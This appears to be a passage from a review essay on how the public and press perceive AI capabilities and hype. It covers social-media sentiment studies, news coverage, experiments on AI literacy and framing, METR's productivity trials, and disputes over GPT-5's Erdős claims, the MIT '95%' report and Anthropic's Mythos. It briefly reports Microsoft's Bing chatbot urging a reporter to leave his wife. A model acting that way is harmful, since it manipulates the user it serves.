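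The studies usually count every post once, however many people saw it. Platforms rank posts, often by how much response they get, so an angry or funny complaint may reach far more readers than a typical one. The shares of positive and negative posts therefore don't show what the public read. Ranking can also affect what people write next. The tweet about the children's book provoked so many replies because it spread widely, and each critical reply counted as a separate negative opinion. Because posts influence one another in this way, statistical tests that treat them as independent will understate the uncertainty in their results.

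Language models write some of the posts about them. Leiter and colleagues found tweets written entirely by ChatGPT within weeks of its release. They removed 15 accounts that posted too regularly to be human, while Koonchanok and colleagues excluded the most active 1% of users. Neither method would catch a person who asks a chatbot to write one complaint. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they had no reliable way to identify machine-written posts in their data. The problem probably affects studies of long-term trends more than short-term comparisons, because the amount of machine-written text has grown since 2022.

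### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They extracted 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and used a program to identify the kind of situation each sentence described and the part AI played in it. For example, the program classed the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" as a warning, with artists as the speakers. These categories give more information than positive or negative labels, which would class both a warning about AI and a complaint that it doesn't work as negative.

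News coverage of AI grew tenfold after the release of ChatGPT. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in it, and AI became more closely associated with danger. Ryazanov and colleagues note that most earlier studies had found the coverage positive overall, with a slight negative trend. The tenfold figure may be a little high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent ones. They also had to leave out newspapers behind paywalls, including The New York Times.

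Stories about danger increased in the same months that Pew recorded a large rise in public concern. The timing alone doesn't show whether news coverage worried readers, journalists responded to worries that people already had, or journalists and the public reacted to the same events.

The study also mentions a 2022 paper by Nguyen and Hekman, which found that AI coverage in leading newspapers declined after 2018 and suggested that 2018 was the peak year of the hype cycle. ChatGPT came out the same year as their paper. When a technology is still changing, coverage may rise again after an apparent peak.

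### Bareis on how ChatGPT became an object of hype

Bareis closely read a much smaller set of texts to find out who drove the excitement and how. He studied the websites of six chatbots, including older versions from an internet archive, and posts, blogs and statements by 17 prominent figures. Most of these figures were technology executives and investors, but they also included researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also selected 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024 out of more than 800 search results. He identifies four building blocks of the hype.

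- **Strategic ignorance.** Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the models produce likely text. An early ChatGPT page invited users to "Ask me anything!"
- **The weird and eerie.** Journalists and users publicized unsettling behavior. The best-known case was a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
- **The battle.** The press covered competition between technology companies as an arms race. Bareis found this language more in the newspaper than among the executives, and quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him.
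- **Crossing the line of the normal.** Public figures described AI as a route to either salvation or catastrophe. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and another statement soon compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Bareis argues that fearful warnings and hopeful promises fed the same hype. Someone who warns that a chatbot's successors could take over civilization is also telling people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Both messages attract attention, make the present look like a turning point and give a few famous people the authority to describe the future. Meanwhile, he says, questions about who owns the models and data get less attention. He points out that no company paused development after the letter. He advises denying these famous people a platform, since even criticism of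 their claims keeps the public talking about them.

Some of his evidence is strong. The early web page promised more than ChatGPT could do, and a reader could easily finish the Bing story more impressed than repelled. The nine tweets that called ChatGPT scary because of its abilities also mix admiration with fear. But the web pages for three of the six chatbots in his study, from Google, IBM and Mistral, were fairly sober, so companies did not all sell their products in the same way.

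The main objection is that his method could not have shown that a warning was justified. His definition of hype already includes exaggeration. He also chose the articles himself, without counting how often each theme appeared or comparing the articles with coverage of another technology. If praise, fear and criticism all feed hype, almost any public statement about AI will seem to confirm the theory. A warning can attract attention and still be right, as a flood warning can. Putting Hinton and Bengio in the same network as chief executives also doesn't show that they had the same motives.

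At least one of Bareis's technical judgments has also aged badly. He wrote that it was unsurprising that language models had trouble with logic, because nobody had designed them for it, but later models have become very good at mathematics.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether fear and promise have the same effect. They could give one group an article about AI's dangers, a second group an article about its benefits and a third group an article about its errors, and then ask everyone how powerful they think the technology is. If Bareis is right, the first two groups should give similar answers, and both should rate AI as more powerful than the third group does.

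## Experiments on what causes awe and disappointment

Researchers can't easily separate the causes of awe and disappointment using polls and online posts, because the people who know most about language models also use them differently, read different news and often earn their living from them. Experiments can separate causes by assigning one at random, and several teams have done this with the descriptions of AI that participants see. Knowledge is harder to assign because a short experiment can't teach people how AI works, so the best-known research on awe mostly compares people who already know different amounts.

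### People who knew less felt more awe

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel mostly found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. Of 301 people they asked online, 64% expected the opposite, that knowing more makes people want to use AI more. All 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

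The first study compared 27 countries. It measured knowledge with an index of AI talent built from job titles, programming activity and coursework, and openness with a late 2021 Ipsos survey that asked whether people agreed with four statements, one of which was that AI products make life easier. Agreement was on average about six percentage points lower in a country with twice another's talent score, or just under four after allowing for life expectancy, schooling and income. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows nothing about their work. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

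In the second study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test of AI literacy. They read a one-page report written by ChatGPT, then rated how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. Literacy accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, and those who scored well may have been better students who needed less help with an essay.

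A study of 401 online workers partly addressed that objection. People with lower AI literacy reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender and enthusiasm for technology.

Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts whether people will find a joke funny may assume that it has a sense of humor, which would seem magical in a machine. People who know about pattern matching wouldn't assume this. To test the explanation, they asked 1,006 US adults how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and whether they would prefer AI or a human for tasks such as inventing a recipe.

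They then used mediation analysis, which splits a statistical link into parts. Suppose each extra correct answer changes the "magical" rating by *a*, and each extra point on that rating changes the preference for AI by *b* among people with the same literacy. Then *a* × *b* is the part of the link between literacy and preference that runs through the rating. In this sample, each correct answer went with a fall of 0.10 points in the preference for AI, and the path through the rating accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 points of that, or perhaps a tenth to a third. The calculation can't establish whether seeing AI as magical comes before preferring it, since people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical.

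The fifth study is the most useful for separating awe from a high estimate of AI's ability. It gave 1,000 people a 17-question literacy test, then asked about magic, awe, fear of AI's effect on humanity, and AI's ability to do seven tasks, from composing a song to piloting a plane. The table shows the average difference in these responses associated with five more correct answers on the test.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Difference for five more correct answers |
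|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.65 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.70 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.45 |
| AI is capable of the seven tasks | +0.35 |
| Openness to AI products | −0.20 |

People who knew more about AI rated it as more capable and feared it less, yet they felt less awe and were slightly less open to it. This suggests that awe is more than a high estimate of ability. The link between low AI literacy and openness was stronger among people with similar fear and similar estimates of ability. But the difference in openness was small, and literacy accounted for only about half a percent of its variation in this sample.

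Careless answering could explain some of these results. Someone who clicks quickly through a survey will do badly on a knowledge test and may also agree with any statement about awe, magic or fear, which would make them look like an awestruck novice. This can't be the whole explanation, because low scorers gave lower ratings for capability.

### When the job needs no human trait

In the last study, the researchers randomly gave each of 1,006 members of a consumer panel one of two lists of ten tasks and asked whether they would prefer a human or AI to make the key decision in each task. The lists covered the same fields, but only one contained tasks that seem to need human traits. In news, for example, that list had writing an opinionated editorial, while the other had checking facts and sources.

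On the list of tasks that seemed to need human traits, people with five more correct answers leaned about 0.6 points further toward the human. On the other list, where the work has nothing magical about it, they leaned about 0.4 points further toward AI. This fits the earlier finding that knowledgeable people think AI is more capable.

Participants were randomly assigned to a list, so the study is good evidence that the type of task changes how knowledge relates to openness. It supports the explanation only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure magic or awe this time. It also can't show that teaching people about AI would make them like it less, because nobody in any of the seven studies was taught about AI.

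In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, the same researchers nevertheless warn that education "may inadvertently dampen adoption". They also describe knowledgeable consumers as focused on AI's technical limits and ethical problems, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that these people rated AI as more capable and more ethical than others did.

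The seven studies used two different literacy tests and several kinds of participants, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but the same team ran all of them. Other research suggests the opposite. Michael Horowitz and colleagues, in *Adopting AI* (2023), surveyed US adults in 2018 and 2020 and found that people with more familiarity and expertise were more supportive of self-driving vehicles and AI in surgery, though not of autonomous weapons. The AI experts in Pew's survey were also much more hopeful than the public. These results may not conflict with the reversal in the last study, because people probably think of driving as requiring skill more than personality. But they do rule out a general law that people who learn about AI come to like it less.

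### The same model described as better or worse

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a model changes what people think of it. They randomly assigned 162 Americans to one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, with each family ranging from weak to strong. A web page introduced the model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants saw an accurate page. The others saw the page for a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5.

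Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: reproducing a target picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task won $10. Participants rated the model before and after the session. After each task, they also said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

| Description of the model | Perceived intelligence before use (1–7) | Expected usefulness and ease (1–5) | Models these people actually used |
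|---|---|---|---|
| Better than it was | 5.46 | 4.21 | 36 weak, 18 middling |
| Accurate | 5.33 | 4.05 | 18 weak, 18 middling, 18 strong |
| Worse than it was | 4.79 | 3.96 | 18 middling, 36 strong |

Underselling lowered perceived intelligence by 0.54 points compared with an accurate description, while overselling raised it by only 0.13, an increase that could easily be due to chance. People may already have thought so well of these models that an advertisement could do little to improve their opinion.

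Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the description had no effect, so a researcher who makes many comparisons is likely to find some small p-values by chance. The simplest correction for six comparisons lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008. At that threshold, perceived intelligence still differs significantly between undersold and oversold users (p = 0.0009) and between undersold users and those given an accurate description (p = 0.007). The difference in expected usefulness between oversold and undersold users (p = 0.029) is no longer significant.

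Another problem is that the paper describes participants giving their first ratings before they saw the web page, in which case the page could not have influenced those ratings. This is probably a writing error, since such a large difference in perceived intelligence would rarely arise by chance.

After the session, undersold users thought better of their model and oversold users thought worse of it. The researchers conclude that the gap between the groups "did not fully close", and the paper's title depends on this. But they report neither each group's average ratings after use nor a test of the difference between them, and the direction of the changes doesn't show whether the gap closed. The gap in perceived intelligence was 0.67 points before use. If oversold users had come down by 0.3 and undersold users had gone up by 0.2, a gap of 0.17 would remain. If both had moved by 0.4, undersold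 users would have ended up with the higher opinion.

Even if a gap remained, it would be hard to interpret because the groups used different models. Oversold users could not have the strongest model in a family, because there was no better model to present it as, and undersold users could not have the weakest. The researchers accounted for the true model when they examined changes of opinion, and found that opinions fell further the more a page exaggerated. That result is more reliable, although opinions that start higher also have more room to fall.

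### Expectations and the quality of the work

A program scored the finished work, and better models produced better work regardless of the description. Whether the model had met a person's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, with a correlation of about 0.5. Whether they had become more confident in working with it also predicted the change, but the quality of their work did not. This roughly fits expectation-disconfirmation theory, under which a good answer should improve your opinion only if you expected a worse one.

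Two features of the measurements may exaggerate the contrast. "Did it exceed your expectations?" and "Has your opinion of it gone up?" are nearly the same question, so a strong link between the answers isn't surprising. The measure of quality was also noisy. The program's scores correlated reasonably well with human raters' scores for the pictures (0.58) but poorly for the messages (0.17) and acronyms (0.16), and the human raters did not agree much with one another either. Such random errors weaken correlations, so quality may matter more than it appears to.

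In the ratings after each task, overselling did not clearly disappoint users more than an accurate description did. On a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded expectations), oversold users gave the picture task an average of 1.50, and users with an accurate description gave it 1.56. Both groups averaged 2.30 for the job message. The description made a detectable difference only on the acronyms, which undersold users rated 2.37, compared with 2.06 for oversold users and 1.98 for the accurate group. The higher rating from undersold users may partly reflect the strong models most of them had.

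The descriptions did affect how people worked, at least on the acronym task. Users given the overselling description sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, as if waiting for the model to produce something brilliant. Those given the underselling description wrote fewer, longer messages and contributed more ideas. The acronym task always came last, so the effect may have depended on the task being open-ended or on the time users had already spent with the model.

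Morabito and colleagues also argue that public leaderboards based on users' votes measure expectations at least as much as the models. Their experiment doesn't support this claim for the best-known leaderboard, LMArena, which hides the models' names until people have voted. The argument applies better when people rate a product whose name and advertising they know, as in most of the reactions on Reddit.

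### Human words and frightening articles

Descriptions of a model's motives, like descriptions of its quality, can affect how people react to it. Scientific American reported on an experiment that found an "AI placebo effect". People who expected a chatbot to be caring had a more positive conversation with it than people who expected the same system to have bad intentions. Critics of AI hype have long suspected that everyday words have a similar effect, and that reading that a model "thinks" or "decides" gives people an inflated idea of it.

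Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested that suspicion with 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that choose what a website shows you. Half of these readers got a version that used human terms, saying that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half got a version that referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

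The wording made almost no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with and without an effect. Unlike p-values, they can provide evidence that there was no effect. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favored no difference, and the other was inconclusive. The study could still have missed a small effect. It could also have missed a change in readers' ideas of what a model is like inside, because most of the questions were about society.

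A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, so a single reading session can change people's opinions. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but this result is less reliable because the survey questions about it were different before and after the reading. The study did not test whether either change lasted.

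These readers also provide a partial test of Bareis's claim that frightening warnings advertise the power of AI. They became gloomier about AI, but if Bareis is right, they should also have become more convinced that AI will match doctors and replace experts. They did not clearly do so, as the results on the combined measure of such beliefs were about seven times as probable if the articles had no effect as if they had one. The evidence on loss of human control was inconclusive.

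After reading the frightening articles, people described a chatbot in slightly more human terms. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of only 2.7 for this effect, which most statisticians would call weak evidence, though they call it strong themselves.

### Companions, tools and machines

Changing the message had more effect than changing the wording. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed each of three groups a different video, less than five minutes long. One explained how language models generate text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible social companions. A fourth group watched no video. The 470 participants, who had no special knowledge of AI or computing, then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having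 intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video rated models' cognitive capacities higher than the others did (5.00 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). They also gave higher ratings for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62), though they still mostly denied that models have emotions. None of the videos affected ratings for bodily capacities such as tiredness. The result held when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, and it appeared again in a new sample of 604 people nine months later.

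Here too, a more humanlike impression did not make people trust the models more. Trust in the models' answers was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31).

The machine video offers a small test of the warning that explaining AI spoils its appeal. People who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48) and were more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted. Five minutes of explanation teaches much less than a course in AI, and people who feel positive about the models may not be willing to use a product. But the experiment assigned the explanation at random, and it seems to have made the models more attractive.

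In the second sample, Chen and colleagues also gave people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. People agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen, with one exception: when an answer contradicted itself, agreement fell to 57% among people who had seen the machine video, compared with an average of 62% across all groups.

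Using the model seemed to weaken the effect of the companion video. People who answered Theta's questions before rating mental capacities gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, while those who had only seen the video gave 5.83. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. Real models rarely contradict themselves that often, so ordinary use might have a different effect.

### Why one answer misleads

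People who try a chatbot usually judge its abilities from a few questions rather than a representative set of tasks. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make these judgments in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants a question that a person or a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

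The judgments were consistent enough for a program to predict them. People changed their minds more after a wrong answer than after a right one. Their patterns of judgment fit human abilities better than the uneven abilities of language models.

A better model can be more disappointing if its successes lead people to use it for harder work. Suppose a firm has 100 routine questions and 100 hard ones. Model A gets 90% of the routine questions and 10% of the hard ones right. After seeing it fail on a hard question, the staff use it only for routine questions, and it fails on 10% of what they ask. Model B gets 92% of the routine questions and 60% of the hard ones right. After seeing it give an impressive answer to a hard question, the staff use it for everything, and it fails on 24% of what they ask.

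| | Questions the staff give it | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 routine | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Model B | 100 routine, 100 hard | 152 | 48 | 24% |

The numbers are invented, but Vafa and his coauthors found a similar effect. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than simpler ones on the questions people chose to give them. Model B is still more useful if somebody checks its answers, since it gets 62 more right. If nobody does, the firm may well conclude that the improved model is worse.

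Someone whose first question happens to hit a weak spot can just as easily make the reverse mistake, deciding that the model is useless and never finding out what it does well. The study used models from 2024 and simulated people's choices about when to use them, so the size of the problem today is uncertain. As models make fewer mistakes, people will notice fewer, but they may also stop checking for them.

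### Feeling faster and being faster

Long experience with a task does not reliably correct such impressions. In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

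Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Because so few people took part, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

Several things could produce this error. Typing a request and waiting for the answer is less tiring than writing code, and people may mistake less effort for less time. They also remember the times AI produced a working function in seconds more easily than the minutes they spent correcting its other suggestions. And once programmers have finished a task with AI, they can't repeat it afresh without AI to compare the times.

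Skeptics often cited the trial as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers, but even then it didn't support so broad a claim. The programmers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and had high standards. A newcomer writing a small program from scratch might have saved a great deal of time with the same tools.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had found that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them unaided. Among the tasks they did submit, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, although both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because the missing tasks were likely to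 be those where AI helped most. It decided to redesign the experiment.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025. Since then programmers have moved to agents, and the models in the first trial are several generations old. Programmers may still make the same error in their estimates with newer models, because it came from how people judge their own time. The Anthropic staff who told Sacher and colleagues that AI had greatly shortened their tasks may have been right, but like METR's programmers, they were estimating their own time.

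The refusals to work without AI show that people value it, possibly because it saves time, makes the work less tedious or lets them take on jobs they would otherwise avoid.

### From an hour online to years of public opinion

Apart from METR's trials, most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and recruited participants from paid survey sites. These participants are more attentive than ordinary readers, partly because researchers exclude inattentive ones. Hou and colleagues excluded 85 of their 900 participants for failing a reading test. Someone who sees the same article on a phone may read only the headline, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of seeing it once.

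Public opinion also depends on repetition. Suppose each article moves a reader's opinion by *s* points, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated change survives until the next article. After many articles, the total change approaches *s* / (1 − *f*). If *s* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.9, the total approaches half a point, ten times the effect of one article. If *f* = 0.2, it approaches only about 0.06. A single-session experiment can estimate *s* but not *f*, so the same result could mean that news coverage gradually changes public opinion or that it hardly matters.

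Outside an experiment, people also choose what they read. An enthusiast may never open an article about catastrophic risk, and a worried person may read one every day. People also hear conflicting messages, talk to colleagues, and sometimes lose work to the technology. Losing work may affect concern about AI more than any choice of words, and an experiment with funny acronyms doesn't come close to reproducing it.

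So these experiments can't explain the jump in Americans' concern in the months after ChatGPT's release, but they can make some explanations less likely. If readers barely react when an article replaces "mechanisms" with "thinks", a change in journalists' vocabulary is unlikely to have caused the jump, unless the effect builds up with repetition. Frightening content is a more likely cause, since it did change opinions of AI's effect on society within an hour.

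In a longer experiment, researchers could offer a random half of a standing survey panel a year's subscription to the strongest models, leave the other half to their usual habits, and ask everyone the same questions every few months about awe, ability, trust and concern. They would also have to record which tasks people tried and time some of those tasks, because the programmers in METR's study could not reliably say afterwards how long their own work had taken.

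## Four disputed claims about AI, followed to their outcome

An argument may take a year to get from the first headline to the evidence that settles it. Case histories can follow it for that long, unlike an hour-long experiment, but they cover only a few claims. Of the four cases here, one began with OpenAI's staff, two with Anthropic, and one with researchers who found that companies were getting little for their money.

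### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and sometimes one was published in a journal years ago.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem listed as open, and it pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to look for more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The change from "listed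 as open" to "previously unsolved" made a successful literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*. Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, but they were right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, compared the episode to an earlier OpenAI "solution" that he had found misleading. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the blunder the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

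The check took only days because anyone could read the papers. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose own posts had added to the confusion, said he had been excited about how GPT-5 could help people find and connect existing knowledge. The Decoder reported that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, similarly thought such models were most useful for basic research tasks such as searching the literature.

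Literature search was more valuable than the jokes implied. Within months, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, according to a tally that Tao started. Most of this help was literature search, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into a proof that nobody had written down.

In 2026 the models began to settle questions that really were open. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, list the main events up to October:

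- **May:** a language model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- **August:** OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science.
- **September:** AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize.
- **October:** OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

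The May result also came from an OpenAI model, seven months after Weil's post. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It implies the original hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026).

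This proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Members of the Lean community compiled and confirmed it independently, so mathematicians did not have to trust Anthropic about it. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, or some 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. When DeepTech reported on it, nobody yet understood the argument well enough to explain why the hypothesis is true.

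Benchmark scores changed just as much. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unpublished questions, so a model can't do well just by finding the paper with the answer. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, three months before the Erdős posts. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

### How young mathematicians took the results

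Brandenberger and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected to find it harder to get an academic post. More than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research, according to DeepTech, and over half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it. Of those with an AI subscription, 62% paid for it with their own money.

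These mathematicians were worried because the models had become good at the part of the job that many of them had trained for. They rarely complained that the models didn't work. One respondent had published proofs that AI discovered, and thought the results were nice and good for a CV, but was "not proud of them". Another described a visitor who heard about a lab's unfinished problem and later sent the lab's head an AI-generated proof.

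The survey is weaker evidence about young mathematicians in general. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal "temperature check" and distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats. People who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. The 69.9% figure also includes anyone whose chance of staying fell, whether from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%. Headlines about 70% of young mathematicians rethinking their careers therefore overstate the finding. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

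Some of their seniors were more hopeful. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, agree that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. But they expect mathematicians to remain necessary for understanding, judging and explaining mathematics, and want universities to hire people for those abilities rather than mainly for how many papers they publish. Many of the survey's respondents might well accept this forecast but not want to do that kind of work.

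### The report that 95% of companies got nothing

In August 2025, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* reported that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". It attributed the failures mainly to tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, a problem that better agents would solve. NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together, therefore had an interest in this explanation, though less obviously in the 95% figure.

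The number spread quickly, and reports applied it to different things. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, covered it on August 18 under the headline that 95% of generative AI *pilots* were failing. RCPmag's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) applied it to *investments* in the headline and to *businesses* in the text. A blog post, *State of AI in Business 2025* (2025), connected it to warnings of an AI bubble and said that some investors were betting against AI shares. A company may run ten pilots and profit from one, so a failure rate for pilots differs from a failure rate for companies.

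Defenders of AI could quote the same report. According to Fortune (2025), it found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without permission, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. If those employees saved time, the results of formal projects would not show it.

The 95% comes from the report's figures for tools built for a specific task. Of the organizations it covered, 60% had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. The table shows these figures as proportions of one another, which the headlines left out.

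| Kind of tool | Ran a pilot | Succeeded | Success rate among pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for a specific task | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General chatbot, such as ChatGPT | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Four-fifths of the organizations had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they could not have failed with one. Among those that had, the failure rate was about 75%. The journalists were only partly to blame for the confusion, because the report's summary also said that only 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were producing millions in value.

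The evidence behind the percentages was thin. NANDA reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and collected 153 survey responses at industry conferences. A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the result depended on what people remembered and chose to mention. If the 5% refers to the 52 organizations, it amounts to two or three of them.

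A company can also benefit from a tool without seeing the effect in its accounts. Suppose a firm with annual costs of $100 million gives 20 lawyers a chatbot for $30 a month each, or $7,200 a year. If each lawyer saves two hours a week for 48 weeks, and an hour is worth $100, the firm gains $192,000 worth of time. That is about 27 times the price of the chatbot, but less than 0.2% of the firm's costs, and its accountants would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary changes in rent and wages. If the lawyers don't spend the saved hours working, the firm gains nothing, yet it could report "no measurable impact" in either case.

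Later surveys got different results because they asked different questions. A Wharton survey of about 800 business leaders in 2025 found that roughly three-quarters saw a positive return on generative AI. In McKinsey's global survey of 1,993 people that year, 61% said AI had made no difference to their company's overall earnings. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. All three findings can be true, because a project can repay its cost and still be too small to affect a whole company's results.

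The claim that 95% of companies get nothing from AI was therefore wrong, or at least NANDA never showed it. But later and larger surveys supported the skeptics' more modest claim that most companies could not identify a clear effect on their earnings. AI companies' revenue has grown since then, which suggests that many customers think AI is worth paying for, although it doesn't show that they profit from it. The surveys also mostly describe the period before agents came into wide use.

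### The model Anthropic would not release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix faults in their own software. Anthropic called this program Project Glasswing and put more than $100 million into it.

Critics suspected that this was marketing, the kind of frightening warning that Bareis says feeds hype. Withholding the model also prevented most outsiders from testing the claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a correspondent who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and wanted to know what part people had played in the results. OpenAI had set a precedent in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released that version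 in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Others took the warning at face value. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from a policy institute, urged governments to treat Mythos and the wider trend in AI hacking as a national security risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took an intermediate position. In *Claude Mythos #3*, he argued that Mythos did not break the trend if you allowed for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that hacking ability had now crossed a frightening threshold. Robert Wiblin, whose own video about Mythos had drawn accusations of alarmism, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

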